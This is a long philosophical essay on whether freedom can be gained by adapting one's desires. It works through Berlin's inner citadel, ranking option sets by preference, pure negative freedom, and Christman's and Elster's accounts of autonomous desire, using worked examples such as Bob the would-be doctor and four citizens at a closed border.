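The rule goes wrong even before Bob adapts. Suppose the new government had closed the agricultural colleges instead, while he still wanted to be a doctor. We would then compare {doctor, farmer} with {doctor}. Being a doctor is the only essential option and both sets contain it, so they tie at 1 to 1. The rule therefore implies that forcing Bob to be a doctor would have taken no freedom from him, which is Hobbes's view of the tennis court again. When a person has a single favourite, the rule measures only whether that favourite is open, so it is a formal version of freedom as nonfrustration. Its underlying mistake, which adaptation makes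 more vivid, is to give no weight to options that the person would turn down.

### What a reasonable person might prefer

One way to repair the rule is to replace Bob's actual preferences with those a person could reasonably have. According to Costella, Jones and Sugden proposed this in 1982, followed by Pattanaik and Xu in 1998 and Nehring and Puppe in 1999. In a simple version, an option is essential if at least one reasonable person would rank it first. Some reasonable people would rather be doctors and others farmers, so both options are essential. {Doctor, farmer} therefore ranks above {farmer}, by two essential options to one, both before and after Bob adapts.

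This measure also excludes many trivial options. No reasonable person would most want to be beaten to death, so a government that added that option would not make anyone freer.

The drawback is that somebody has to say what is reasonable. Costella describes several standards we could use: an objective one, the preferences Bob might have in the future, those of his social group, or those that a large enough share of the population has. She objects that no definition is likely to win general agreement. I doubt that this alone defeats the approach, since courts regularly decide what a reasonable person would have done, even though they don't agree on a theory of reasonableness.

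Some of the definitions have a worse problem, because the preferences they use can adapt too. If "reasonable" means common in Bob's society, the ranking works on the day the medical schools close, because plenty of people still want to be doctors. Two generations later, hardly anyone may have met a doctor or want to be one. Medicine then stops being essential, and the two sets tie again. Berlin's appeal to the general sentiment of society had the same weakness. Using the preferences Bob might have in the future avoids this only if we ignore how likely he is to have them, because the ban has made him much less likely to ever want to practise medicine.

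An objective standard would not change with a person's desires, but it may overlook what matters to the person whose freedom is being measured. If Bob wants most of all to carve spoons for a living, and the experts who decide what is reasonable to want can't imagine anyone ranking that first, then by their ranking a ban on spoon-carving does not reduce his freedom.

### What Bob's own values would allow

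The philosopher Constanze Binder tried to avoid this problem in 2019 by basing the standard of reasonableness on the person's own deeper values or identities. On Costella's summary, her method has two steps. We first rank one option above another only where none of the person's values ranks it lower. This usually leaves some pairs of options unranked, because people's values conflict. We then complete the ranking in every consistent way, and each complete ranking is a preference the person could reasonably have.

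Suppose Bob has two relevant values, curing the sick and working outdoors. The first favours medicine and the second favours farming, so the first step doesn't rank either career above the other. At the second step we can put either one on top, so both are essential, and {doctor, farmer} wins by 2 to 1. A third job, selling insurance by telephone, is worse than medicine for curing the sick and worse than farming for working outdoors. It might still come out on top if it were better than medicine for working outdoors and better than farming for curing the sick. But if it ranked below farming on both values, no consistent ranking could put it first and it would add nothing.

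When Bob adapts, he presumably cares less about curing people and more about fresh air, but he still thinks that doctors cure more people than farmers do. Binder's method uses only how the options rank on each value, not how much weight Bob gives that value, so his adaptation doesn't affect the result. Spoon-carving is safe as well, as long as it ranks first on one of Bob's own values.

To measure his freedom this way, Bob has to know what his deeper values are and how each of them ranks the options, which Costella thinks is a lot to ask. Anyone else who wants to measure it has to get all this information from him. A hundred careers make 4,950 pairs, and comparing each pair under five values takes 24,750 comparisons. No statistical office is going to do this, although a rougher version might be enough when there are only a few options.

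### What a rejected option adds

Costella thinks we can go back to Bob's actual preferences if we use them differently. She starts from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's argument that one reason to value having a choice is that choosing can express something about you. If Bob could have been a farmer, his becoming a doctor shows much more about what he cares about than it would if medicine were the only career open to him. So an option he rejects can still be worth having, because it lets his choice express something about him.

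Not every rejected option does this. Costella argues that an option adds to the *self-expressive value* of a set only if it stands in the right relation to the option the person likes best there. It has to meet three conditions:

- *Comparability*: the person can compare it with the best option all things considered. Bob can compare being a farmer with being a doctor, but not with being the number nine (an odd example, which Costella borrows from the philosopher Ruth Chang).
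- *Absence of indifference*: the person doesn't find the two equally good. If someone would happily toss a coin between an espresso and an americano, taking the espresso expresses nothing about her.
- *Absence of dominated worseness*: at least one of the things the person cares about does not count against the option. Everything Bob cares about favours living a fulfilling life over being beaten to death, so turning down the beating expresses nothing that choosing the fulfilling life didn't express already.

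Before the medical schools close, Bob likes medicine best. He can compare farming with it, he isn't indifferent between them, and farming is better in at least one way he cares about, such as letting him work outdoors. Both careers are therefore essential, so {doctor, farmer} scores 2 and {farmer} scores 1.

After he adapts, farming is his favourite, so we have to test medicine against it. He can still compare the two, and he isn't indifferent, because he now definitely prefers farming. The third condition holds if something he cares about still favours medicine. Costella argues that it does, because adaptation changes how a person weighs his concerns but not what each concern favours. She finds this view in several accounts of adaptive preferences. Colburn says that people who adapt learn to give priority to different aspects of their options. The philosopher Luc Bovens says that they settle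 the conflict between their judgements improperly, without changing the judgements themselves. If this is right, medicine remains essential and the result is 2 to 1 again.

Costella needs much less information than Binder. We only have to know what Bob prefers and, for each option he rejects, whether everything he cares about counts against it. She also explains that the original rule went wrong because it gave no credit to options that a person has but doesn't want.

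However, her solution depends heavily on the claim about how people adapt. The fox in the fable decides that the grapes are sour, not that sweetness matters less to him than he thought, so he now rates them worse by the one standard he is using. If Bob does the same, he may persuade himself that doctors do more harm than good, are miserable and never see their families. Everything he cares about might then favour farming, in which case medicine fails the third condition and the sets tie at 1 to 1. Costella can reply that on Elster's account a person with sour grapes would still take the original option if it became available, so he hasn't really changed his mind. That may be true of many people, but it is a claim about psychology, and it would be surprising if it were true of everyone who had farmed for thirty years.

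The second condition has a similar gap. Bob comes to prefer what he can have, but a person who retreats to the inner citadel may simply stop caring either way. Suppose the prisoner's training leaves her indifferent between leaving and staying. Leaving then fails the test of indifference, so unlocking the door would add nothing to the self-expressive value of her option set. Costella defines adaptation as coming to rank the best remaining option strictly above the lost one, so this prisoner hasn't adapted in Costella's sense. Costella's solution therefore covers people who come to prefer their second choice, but not people who extinguish the desire, as Berlin's sages do.

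Costella herself identifies a further limit, which she calls higher-order adaptation. A society may shape what a woman cares about so thoroughly that all her concerns count against an option. Her example is a woman in a conservative society who judges a miniskirt worse than a long, prudish dress in every respect. Costella says that being able to wear the miniskirt may add to the woman's freedom but doesn't add to her self-expression. She treats this as a separate problem from Bob's. The cases do differ, since Bob's concerns stayed the same and the woman's did not, but a government that wanted contented subjects would have good reason to aim for higher-order adaptation.

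Costella's ranking also has difficulty with religious freedom. She discusses a diner, Chris, who chooses tofu noodles over steak because he cares about sustainability, animals and good food, all of which favour the noodles. She accepts that he can still express something by turning down the steak, but only because other people around him eat meat and he wants to take a stand against them. She doubts that the steak would add anything in a society without meat lovers. Suppose that, for a devout woman, every other religion is worse than her own in every way. As long as she has neighbours of other faiths, the freedom to join them lets her express her loyalty by staying. If the state drives those neighbours out, then by the same reasoning she loses nothing further when it bans their religions. Most people would say that the ban makes her less free, whether or not it removes a way of expressing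 herself. Costella could agree, because she claims only that such options add no self-expressive value, and allows that they may add to freedom in some other way. But then her ranking measures only one of the things that make freedom valuable, and we would need another way to measure the rest.

### Which options count, and how much

Bob's old options included all his new ones and one more career, so we could say that he had lost an option without asking about his preferences. The comparison is harder when a government removes one option and adds another.

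Suppose it shuts the medical schools and founds a college of beekeeping, so Bob's options change from {doctor, farmer} to {farmer, beekeeper}. He has always wanted to be a doctor and finds beekeeping only mildly interesting as an alternative to farming. If something he cares about gives him a reason to choose each of the three careers, all three meet Costella's conditions and are essential. Each set contains two essential careers, so the sets tie. They also tie if a reasonable person could rank any of the three first, or if each ranks first by one of Bob's deeper values.

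With these repairs, the result is the same before and after Bob adapts, as intended. But they use preferences only to decide whether an option counts, and each option that counts adds exactly one to the total. Taylor's complaint about traffic lights therefore still applies in a milder form, because in this count the new college fully makes up for the loss of the career Bob had planned his life around. For the ranking to show that he has lost something, medicine would need more weight than beekeeping. If the extra weight comes from how much Bob cares about medicine, it will shrink as he learns to care about it less.

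## Do definitions of freedom that leave out desire escape the problem?

If a person's desires determine how much each option counts toward her freedom, those weights will change when her desires adapt. The obvious solution is to define freedom without mentioning desires. The political philosopher Hillel Steiner does this, and so do Carter and Kramer (2008). In *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom*, they hold that a person is unfree to do something if and only if the conduct or dispositions of other people prevent her from doing it. On this view, called *pure negative freedom*, it doesn't matter whether the action is worth doing or whether she wants to do it. Huseynli (2023), in *Bivalent Social Freedom*, accepts that someone can then be free to kill innocent people, provided that nobody is inclined to stop the attempt.

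In their 2007 article "Counterfactual Success and Negative Freedom", the political scientist Keith Dowding and the philosopher Martin van Hees state the definition in terms of possible worlds, or ways things might have been. A person is free to do x if she succeeds in the closest worlds where she is able to do x and tries. These worlds differ from ours only as much as needed for her to be able and to try. In the prisoner's case, she pushes at the door with the lock and the warden as they are, and she fails in year six just as she did in year one.

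The words "able to" exclude obstacles that have nothing to do with other people. Kramer, for instance, cannot run a mile in under three minutes. In the closest worlds where he can and tries, presumably nobody stops him, so by this definition he is free to do it. Kramer disagrees, because he defines being free to do something as being able to do it. But he calls this a mere inability rather than an unfreedom, since nobody is stopping him.

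He wants this extra category partly so that freedom can be measured. Steiner measures a person's overall freedom as the number of things she is free to do, divided by that number plus the number of things she is unfree to do. Kramer's fraction is more complicated, but neither would give a usable value if it included mere inabilities, because there are infinitely many of them. Nobody can fly around the Milky Way once, twice, or any other number of times. If all of these counted as freedoms, the top and bottom of the fraction would both be infinite, and if they counted as unfreedoms, the bottom would be.

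### One book and two readers

Dowding and van Hees argue that a person's freedom can still depend on desires even if the definition of freedom doesn't mention them. Their example has two people, Ami and Fred, and a single copy of a book. To fill in some details, suppose the book is in a shop, Ami lives next door, and Fred lives across town.

Suppose Ami wants the last copy of a book and will buy it as soon as the shop opens. If Fred tried to get it, he would find an empty shelf, so he is unfree to get it. Then Ami reads a bad review and loses interest. If Fred tried now, the book would be there, so he is free to get it. Fred has gained a freedom because Ami's desires changed.

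Ami's loss of interest does remove an obstacle for him, but the result seems more worrying when many people want the book. Suppose that a hundred people are queuing for it. Only the person at the front is free to get it. If all hundred lose interest and go home, all of them are free to get it, because any one of them who came back would find it on the shelf. With scarce goods, then, the total of people's freedoms is highest when nobody wants the goods.

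In their other example, Fred loses a freedom because his own desires change. Ami now cares less about the book than about doing whatever Fred does. She knows him well enough to predict whether he will go to the shop, and she acts on her prediction without waiting to see. If they both go, she gets there first. The following rankings, where 1 is best, are one way to produce the result:

| What happens | Ami | Fred at first | Fred later |
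|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goes to the shop | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Only Ami goes | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Only Fred goes | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Both go, and Ami gets the book | 1 | 4 | 3 |

At first Fred would rather stay at home whatever Ami does. Ami predicts this and stays at home too, since she would rather neither of them went to the shop than go alone. Fred is free to get the book, because if he went to the shop on a whim, Ami wouldn't expect it. She would still be at home, and he would get the book.

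Then Fred comes to want the book, and he now prefers to go whether or not Ami does. Ami predicts this as well. She would rather they both go than only Fred, so she goes, and the book is gone by the time he arrives. Fred is now unfree to get it. If he loses interest again, Ami will stay at home and he will be free. He can therefore free himself by giving up a desire, which is the Stoic retreat problem, even though the definition of freedom doesn't mention desire.

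The result depends on Ami acting on a prediction. If she sat at her window and ran down whenever she saw Fred coming, he would be unfree throughout. It also depends on imagining that Fred tries to get the book without wanting it. If we imagined instead that he went because he wanted it, Ami would have predicted this, and again he would be unfree throughout. But then we would be asking what would happen if he *wanted* the book, and that kind of test gave the wrong answer about Groucho Marx and the club.

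### Does it matter whether Ami meant to stop him?

Dowding and van Hees's remedy is to count only intentional prevention as making someone unfree. When Ami buys the book because she would like to read it, she isn't trying to keep it from Fred, so she doesn't make him unfree, and he becomes no freer if she loses interest. The remedy works in the matching example only if Ami doesn't intend to stop Fred there either. Perhaps she doesn't, if she only wants to do as he does.

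Hindriks, who named the Stoic retreat problem, argues that Ami does intend to stop Fred. One test is to imagine a second copy on the shelf. Fred's going without was part of her plan if the extra copy would upset her, but not if she would be happy for them to buy one each. The story could be told either way, but on Hindriks's reading she prevents him intentionally, so Fred still loses a freedom when he comes to want the book and regains it when he stops wanting it.

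The remedy also gives odd results in other cases. In Huseynli's example, a school security guard locks a room that he believes is empty and shuts a student in. The guard didn't mean to confine anybody, so if only intentional prevention counts, he hasn't made the student unfree to leave.

Some people defend the focus on intention by saying that we resent it when others thwart us on purpose. Huseynli replies with the example of a soldier and a hunter who can no longer walk. An enemy shot the soldier on purpose, and a companion shot the hunter by accident. The hunter may well be furious at his companion's carelessness. The soldier may feel no resentment if he thinks his own country's invasion was unjust and the enemy had a right to shoot him.

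Hindriks's own counterexample is an indifferent dictator, who restricts his subjects without intending to because he doesn't care how his projects affect them. Suppose he floods a valley to make a lake for sailing, and the valley contains the only road out of a village. He knows this will trap the villagers, but trapping them is neither his aim nor a means to it. If only intentional prevention counts, he hasn't made them unfree to leave. That is hard to believe, and Hindriks concludes that we should ask whether someone is *responsible* for an obstacle, not whether they intended it.

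This handles the lake example well, but it is hard to say what people are responsible for without relying on a moral view that others may not share. The philosopher Kristján Kristjánsson would ask whether it is appropriate to demand that a person justify the obstacle. Huseynli objects that what is appropriate varies from place to place, so the same conduct could make someone unfree in one town but not in the next. He also reports an objection from the philosopher Ronen Shnayderman about people who physically stop a child abuser. Nobody could reasonably expect them to let the abuser go ahead, so Kristjánsson's account implies that they haven't made him unfree to do it, when they clearly have and were right to.

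Huseynli became interested in these questions at the trials of a friend accused of drug trafficking, who sat in a cage surrounded by soldiers. He thought the arrest was unjust, but he also felt that there would have been something wrong with stopping him from shaking his friend's hand even if the friend had been guilty. He now holds that people are answerable for everything they do, including what they could not foresee. If the wind blows a man against a door and the door locks somebody in, the man will probably apologise, and the person inside can sensibly complain to him but not to the wind.

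If Huseynli is right, asking who is responsible gives the same answers as pure negative freedom, and Ami makes Fred unfree whenever she gets to the book first. A narrower view of responsibility might excuse her for buying a book she wanted to read. It is less likely to excuse her for getting up early to beat Fred to it, since he could fairly ask her to explain herself. So responsibility seems better than intention at identifying which obstacles count, but it doesn't stop Fred's freedom from varying with his desires in the matching example.

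### Causes and meanings

Carter and Kramer think no remedy is needed. Fred's change of desire affects what Ami does, and what Ami does makes Fred unfree. His desires are among the causes of his unfreedom, but they are not part of the meaning of "unfree".

Losing one's appetite affects hunger and weight differently. It makes a person less hungry by itself, because wanting food is part of being hungry. It will probably also make them lighter, but only because they eat less, and we can define weight without mentioning appetite. Berlin objects that defining freedom as nonfrustration treats it like hunger, so that losing a desire can by itself make someone freer. On pure negative freedom, freedom is more like weight, and losing a desire can affect it only by changing something else.

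One can check whether a person's freedom depends on their desires by changing only the desire and keeping everyone else's conduct and dispositions the same. Whether or not Fred wants the book, he is free to get it if Ami is away on holiday and unfree to get it if she has already bought it. The prisoner's warden also behaves the same in year one and year six, yet on the nonfrustration view the prisoner has become free by year six.

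This will not satisfy people who dislike the idea of gaining freedom by losing a desire because of the idea's consequences. A causal link should trouble them just as much. The link also matters to anyone who wants to measure freedom. Dowding and van Hees (2008), in *Counterfactual success again*, say that they want a conception of freedom that will eventually let them compare how free different groups and societies are. On such a measure, a group's score could go up when its members lost a desire, whether the link was causal or conceptual.

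Carter and Kramer seem to be right about the Stoic retreat problem. Berlin's argument needs the premise that nobody can free themselves from an obstacle *merely* by accommodating themselves to it. When Fred loses interest, Ami stays at home and is no longer an obstacle, so he has done more than accommodate himself. Saying that he could now get the book isn't absurd, because it is true.

This freedom is odd, though, because Fred can have the book only as long as he doesn't want it. Kramer can describe what Fred lacks, because he measures overall freedom by combinations that can include conditions, such as wanting a book, as well as actions. Fred can want the book, and he can get it if he doesn't want it, but Ami has made it impossible for him to both want it and get it. She did this before he had any interest in the book, so she was already restricting his overall freedom then.

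### Threats

Defenders of pure negative freedom can keep desire out of the definition as long as they count only prevention as a loss of freedom. Garnett (2022) argues in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty* that a negative theory must also count coercion. Suppose a mugger threatens to stab you unless you hand over your wallet. Carter and Kramer can say that the mugger has prevented you from keeping your wallet *and* staying unhurt. Garnett accepts that this works for most threats, but he thinks people can also be under someone's coercive control without being prevented from doing anything. He therefore thinks freedom requires the absence of both.

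A theory of freedom that counts coercion as well as prevention may face the Stoic retreat problem again in a milder form. Garnett points out that nobody can be coerced into doing something they don't do. A sage who doesn't mind being stabbed will keep his wallet, so the mugger has not coerced him into handing it over. He has escaped the coercion by changing what he cares about, as Epictetus recommended. But the mugger has still prevented him from both keeping the wallet and staying unhurt, and his indifference doesn't change that, so a theory that counts only prevention avoids the problem in this case.

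### What is left for the dictator

Berlin's tyrant conditions his subjects not to want to do what he forbids, but he would still stop anyone who tried. They are therefore no freer than before on the pure negative view of freedom.

A subtler ruler might not need to forbid anything. Suppose a country has 10,000 university places and 50,000 people who want one, so the universities turn 40,000 of them away. The education ministry then spends ten years showing films about how dull and useless a degree is. By the end, only 8,000 of the 50,000 still want a place. Any one of the other 42,000 would get in if they applied. By the definition of pure negative freedom, each of the 50,000 is now free to get a place, although the ministry hasn't added any.

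Carter and Kramer can truthfully say that desires acted here only as causes. But if an official wants as many people as possible to be free to get a place, this reply gives the official no reason to build universities rather than show films, which was part of the worry about the deliberate dictator. A definition without desires solves the Stoic retreat problem, because that problem is about what "free" means. It solves only part of the deliberate dictator problem, which is also about what a ruler can achieve by changing people's desires.

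Measuring what people are free to do together could reduce the remaining problem. Each of the 50,000 could now get a place if the others behaved as expected, but no more than 10,000 could have places at once, before the films or after. Only one of the hundred people in the queue could have had the book, however many of them wanted it. A measure that counted only these joint possibilities would show no increase in freedom from the ministry's films. It would also miss a real gain, since a student who saw through the films can now get a place without having to compete for it.

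Whichever measure we use, the films themselves don't prevent anyone from applying. So if the ministry wronged the 42,000 people it discouraged, we can't explain that wrong as a loss of pure negative freedom.

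## Does it matter who changed the desire, and how?

The education ministry kept the universities open to anyone who applied, so a complaint about its films must be about how they changed people's desires. Berlin's objection to the inner citadel doesn't distinguish between ways of changing a desire. In 1969 he covered both the sage and the tyrant in one sentence, saying that if freedom meant having one's desires satisfied, he could free people, "including myself", by conditioning them to lose the desires he had decided not to satisfy.

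In "Sour Grapes", a 1982 essay that became the title chapter of his book, Elster says he thinks Berlin's sentence about conditioning people out of their desires is ambiguous. Conditioning people is a form of manipulation, so the wants they end up with are not fully their own, and Elster agrees with Berlin that satisfying such wants is a poor measure of freedom. He says the same about wants that adapt without the person noticing. But people can also shape their own characters on purpose, and "conditioning" is an odd word for that. If someone deliberately comes to want only what she can get, her wants are both satisfied and her own. Elster says there is more justification for calling this freedom, in the Stoic sense.

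Berlin could answer that the doors are just as shut even if the sage chose his training with a clear head. So Elster has shown that Berlin had two complaints, one about shut doors and one about tampering with people's wants, and that only the first applies to the sage.

### What Elster counts

Elster distinguishes being free to do a particular thing from being a free person. He says a free person is free to do everything she autonomously wants to do. He compares how free people are by the number and importance of the things each person is both free to do and autonomously wants to do.

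These two formulas give different results when someone renounces a desire. Suppose the prisoner autonomously wants to do five equally important things. She can do four of them, such as reading Latin and seeing her friend, but she can't go home. If she deliberately gives up wanting to go home, she becomes a free person by the first definition, because she can now do everything she wants. But the number of such freedoms she has is still four. To raise it, she would have to start wanting something else she can already do, such as playing chess.

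So Elster's count keeps more of Berlin's objection than his remarks about the Stoics suggest, since nobody can raise their score just by dropping a blocked desire. But Elster gives up Berlin's view that an option counts whether or not anyone wants it. If the warden abolished the chess club before the prisoner had any interest in chess, her score would stay the same.

The count also requires a way to tell which wants are autonomous, and Elster admits that he can't provide one. He can list many mechanisms that produce non-autonomous wants, but he can't say that all other wants are autonomous. Colburn objects that Elster therefore can't explain what is wrong with adaptation, because he has defined autonomy partly as the absence of adaptation.

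For practical purposes Elster falls back on a partial test. If a person wants to do something, and knows that she is free to do it and free not to do it, then a lack of alternatives can't be what made her want it. He therefore counts the things that she wants to do, is free to do and is free not to do. The prisoner's staying in her cell drops out, because she isn't free to leave. It drops out even if she trained herself to want it, so in practice Elster is as strict with the sage as Berlin was. (A Stoic's wish to judge well would still count, provided that he could also judge badly.)

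This test rules out only desires that were adapted to the lack of an option. Berlin's soap advertiser leaves his customers free not to buy, so by this measure his campaign has made them freer. Elster accepts that desires that pass the test may still have disreputable origins of other kinds.

He adds that frustration can be a sign of freedom. If two people can do the same things they want to do, but one also wants many things he can't have, that person is more likely to be free, because his wants evidently haven't shrunk to fit his situation. A sage who has got rid of every desire he can't satisfy lacks this evidence, even if he did so honestly.

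Elster also tentatively proposes a test of the preferences themselves. When the available options change, a preference may fade into indifference, but it should not reverse. By this test, a prisoner who stops caring whether she leaves may be autonomous, while one who comes to prefer staying is not. This fits badly with his claim that adaptation usually works by devaluing what is out of reach, and character planning by seeing more good in what is available. A prisoner who works hard at seeing the good in the prison library might well end up preferring to stay, and she would fail the test although she had planned the change.

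### Christman's test

*Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom* (Christman 1991) gives a fuller account of autonomous desire. It starts with a woman whose culture taught her that women should aspire only to serve their husbands, however unhappy or abusive the marriage. She then moves to a place where women have many other opportunities. Her husband abuses her but tells her that she can leave whenever she likes, and she still wants to stay. Nothing stops her from leaving except her own desires. Christman thinks she is unfree because of how she came to have those desires, and that no theory which looks only at obstacles can explain this.

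He holds that a person's desire is autonomous if it meets four conditions, roughly these:

1. She was in a position to reflect on how the desire developed.
2. She didn't resist that process, or wouldn't have resisted it if she had paid attention to it.
3. Nothing that clouds reflection, such as drugs or emotional stress, explains her lack of resistance, unless she autonomously chose to expose herself to it.
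4. Her reflection and the resulting desires are minimally rational, which means that they contain no obvious inconsistencies.

Philosophers before Christman had often said that a desire is a person's own if she identifies with it, or wants to have it. Colburn repeats a counterexample from Marilyn Friedman. A wife doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she has been brought up to want to be obedient, so she wants to be rid of her reluctance. If a desire is her own only when she approves of it, her reluctance is not her own. Under Christman's test, it would matter how she came to want to be obedient.

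Christman's test concerns how a desire was formed. He says that when he falls in love, his autonomy depends on his attitude to how he came to be in love, not on whom he loves. His account is therefore *content-neutral*, meaning that it never rules out a desire because of what the desire is for. Even a slavish or self-sacrificing desire could pass, since for any desire we can imagine circumstances in which someone would have good reason to develop it.

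Christman therefore explains Berlin's objection differently. Berlin found it absurd that a person could become freer by losing a blocked desire. Christman thinks this seems absurd only when we suspect that the barrier itself forced the person to give up the desire. The books on his shelf block one path across his room, but they don't restrain him, because he has no wish to walk through them. They would restrain him if a fire started and they blocked his only way out. Similarly, he argues, if a person has autonomously given up wanting to go somewhere, a barrier on the way there doesn't restrain them.

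### Four people at a closed border

Suppose a ruler has closed his country's border, and guards turn back anyone who tries to cross. Four citizens used to want to emigrate and now want to stay.

Irena applied for an exit permit for years. After the last refusal she decided to get rid of the wish to leave, and she trained herself much as Epictetus trained his students, beginning with small losses. Tomas, without ever deciding to lose the wish, began to say that foreign cities were dirty and emigrants were lonely, and he would deny that the border had anything to do with it. Vera watched the ruler's films, which show people starving abroad. Pavel's sister, who left before the border closed, wrote to him that work was hard to find and that he would miss their parents. Both things are true, and he would now stay even if the guards left.

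As with the three versions of the prisoner's story, neither nonfrustration nor noninterference separates these four people. Christman's test is supposed to.

Pavel easily meets Christman's conditions. He knows what changed his mind, he has no objection to it, and his reasons are good. But suppose he learns that the ruler's censors deliver only discouraging letters. Everything his sister wrote is still true, but he would probably resent the selection, and if so, he would fail the second condition. If the ruler himself had instead given Pavel a full and accurate account of life abroad, and Pavel had no objection to learning it from him, Pavel would meet the conditions. On Christman's account, then, how a desire changed matters, but who changed it matters only to the extent that the person would mind.

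Vera probably fails Christman's test, because most people who discovered that their ruler had invented a famine would object to having been deceived. Her false beliefs don't settle the matter, since Christman asks only for consistency and her beliefs may be consistent. The case is harder if the films also taught her to be grateful for guidance, so that she would approve of them even after learning how he made them. Christman would then have to say that the films have clouded her reflection. That is plausible if she can no longer think about the subject at all, but less plausible if she thinks about it clearly, starting from values that the ruler gave her.

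There may be fewer people like Vera than Berlin feared. Elster, following the French historian Paul Veyne, argues that rulers usually can't produce such contentment deliberately. Rulers benefit when subjects are content with little, but the subjects become content because constant frustration is hard to bear. If he is right, many people who look like Vera are like Tomas. His argument seems to underrate what a ruler can do by controlling the news, since people don't long for a country they believe is starving. Still, it gives us a reason not to assume that every contented subject has been manipulated.

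Tomas is a borderline case. Suppose a friend convinces him that the closed border changed his mind. He might be horrified, in which case he fails. But he might shrug and say that he is glad something did, because otherwise he would have been miserable for years. If he is thinking clearly when he says this, he seems to meet all four conditions. (In another paper Christman adds that the person must not be deceiving herself, which might catch him.)

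Colburn would say that Tomas's desire was not autonomous, whether or not he would have shrugged, because what caused it worked only as long as he didn't know about it. Colburn compares this to a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. People who buy some in the interval think they want it because it is delicious. If they learn about the frames, they may still want ice cream for reasons they can now give themselves, or they will feel the desire as an unwelcome craving. Likewise, once Tomas knows how the border affected him, he may find other reasons to stay, and the desire could then be his own. This seems a better account of Tomas than Christman's, because being glad that something happened to you is different from having decided on it.

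Irena ought to be the easiest case for Christman, since she made the change herself. Emotional stress might disqualify a decision she made the night after her last refusal, but suppose she made it calmly over several months. She then clearly accepts the training, but not the border closure that made it necessary. Her desire passes if "the process" means only the training, but fails if it includes the ruler's decision to close the border, which she would have resisted if she could. Christman says the person may consider the process at any level of description that does not conflict with a deeper true one, and both of these descriptions are true.

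His remarks about such cases support both answers. He says that a change of desire doesn't increase freedom if the forceful presence of a barrier directly causes it, which sounds like Irena's case. But he also says that if a slave like Epictetus really did extinguish his desires autonomously, his chains would restrain him no more than the books do.

To make this easier to accept, Christman imagines a Tibetan monk who has meditated in one room for years and will never want to leave it. If somebody then chains the door, he says, the monk's freedom of action is unaffected. But the monk gave up his desire to leave before the door was chained, so he hasn't adapted to the chain. At most, the example shows that a barrier doesn't reduce the freedom of a person who had already lost interest in what lies behind it. The monk gains no freedom, whereas Irena's case is supposed to show that someone can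 *gain* freedom by losing interest in what a barrier already blocks.

### The border is still closed

Christman reports that Arneson rejects even the most favourable version of this argument, holding that a contented slave is no freer than a miserable one, even if the contented slave changed his character through careful reflection. Christman suspects that Arneson doesn't take the change seriously enough, because we find it hard to believe that anyone could be truly indifferent to locks and chains, and so we keep imagining that the slave still has the desire he gave up.

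That may explain some people's reactions, but the objection doesn't need a hidden desire. Even if Irena has no wish to leave at all, the guards would still turn her back if she tried. Brixel, in a doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago, makes a related complaint about most current theories that equate freedom with autonomy. They explain a coerced person's unfreedom as something wrong in her relation to herself, such as an impaired ability to adjust her desires. But Irena could be unfree because of the guards even if nothing is wrong with how she relates to her desires.

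A defender of positive freedom can accept all this and reply that "freedom" names two goods: mastery of one's own desires and the range of options that other people leave open. A person can have either without the other. Christman's abused wife has the option of leaving but did not form her desires freely, whereas Irena formed hers carefully but has few options. Christman himself holds that freedom requires self-government in addition to the absence of restraints, so he need not say that one makes up for a lack of the other. He gets into difficulty only when he lets a person's autonomous desires determine what counts as a restraint.

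This reply seems right, but it supports the inner citadel less than it may appear to. Suppose Irena's neighbour reflected just as carefully and knew that she could train herself out of wanting to leave, but kept the desire because she thinks people ought to mind being shut in. Her desire also passes Christman's test, and she is no less the master of herself than Irena is. So Irena did not become self-governing by giving up the desire. She gained peace of mind, which her neighbour lacks. The training may also have improved her control over her desires in general, which would be a real gain in positive freedom, but she could have gained as much control by giving up cigarettes.

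### Losing the taste for freedom

Irena and her neighbour also differ in what they are likely to do about the border. Berlin treats whether a door is open as separate from whether anyone wants to go through it, and he may be right to do so when defining freedom. But if nobody wants to cross a border, nobody will campaign to open it.

The philosopher Ann Cudd argues in *Wanting Freedom* (2012) that lacking freedom reduces people's desire for it. She distinguishes autonomy, roughly the ability to act on one's own beliefs and desires and follow one's own plan of life, from *social freedom*, the social conditions that support everyone's autonomy. When those conditions are missing, people sensibly make the best of what they have, and their choices help to keep things as they are.

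For example, a mother who can't find good child care takes part-time work instead of asking the child's father to compromise his career. This may be the best choice she has, but it gives her less experience and fewer chances of a good job later. It also adds to the impression that looking after children is women's work, which makes other women more likely to make the same choice. Cudd thinks shame and low self-esteem reinforce this by narrowing people's view of what they could hope to be. So adaptation can do harm that none of the measures of one person's freedom capture. Irena's peace of mind may leave Pavel's children worse off if she would otherwise have organised the petition.

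Cudd hopes that the process also works in reverse, so that people who gain some freedom will want more. She supports this with the American political philosopher John Rawls's principle that people enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more as those abilities become more complex. Her example is the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which lends poor women enough to buy a stove or a mobile phone and start a small business. She reports that 68% of its borrowers have risen above the poverty line, and that many have won political office.

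The women's decisions to run for office suggest a growing desire for freedom, but the poverty figure shows only that borrowers became less poor. Cudd's opening example counts against her, since she complains that Americans, who have had considerable freedom, readily trade it for security. The claim that losing freedom weakens the desire for it seems better supported than the claim that having freedom strengthens that desire.

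Cudd also says that desiring or valuing freedom is an essential part of achieving it. Steven Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, thinks that most people who live autonomously become autonomous by pursuing other things, and that autonomy contributes to a person's good whether or not she wants it. The mother in Cudd's example might illustrate his view, since she may never think about autonomy but would have more of it if she could find a nursery.

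### Who may say that a desire is not someone's own?

If autonomy is good for people who don't want it, and if some of their wants are not their own, then someone else may feel entitled to overrule them. This was Berlin's main fear about positive freedom. He warned that a ruler who claims to know what people's "real" selves want can bully and torture people in the name of their own freedom.

Christman replies that this danger comes from theories that require a free person to have the right values, and his does not. A confirmed egoist with consistent desires that nobody manipulated is free, however bad his values are. An official also could not plausibly claim to know that someone's beliefs and desires are inconsistent, because he would have to know her mind better than she does. Christman does consider requiring that a person's beliefs fit the evidence, which would let an outsider step in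 when he has facts she lacks. But he points out that even Mill allowed people to stop a man who is about to walk onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe.

This deals with the fourth condition but not with the second, which concerns whether a person *would* have resisted if she had attended to how her desire developed. An official who has never met Vera could claim to know that about her from a general theory of how films affect people. He might say the same about a nun, or about any woman who likes keeping house. If Vera says she wants to stay, he can answer that someone in her position would say that, and she may have no way to prove him wrong.

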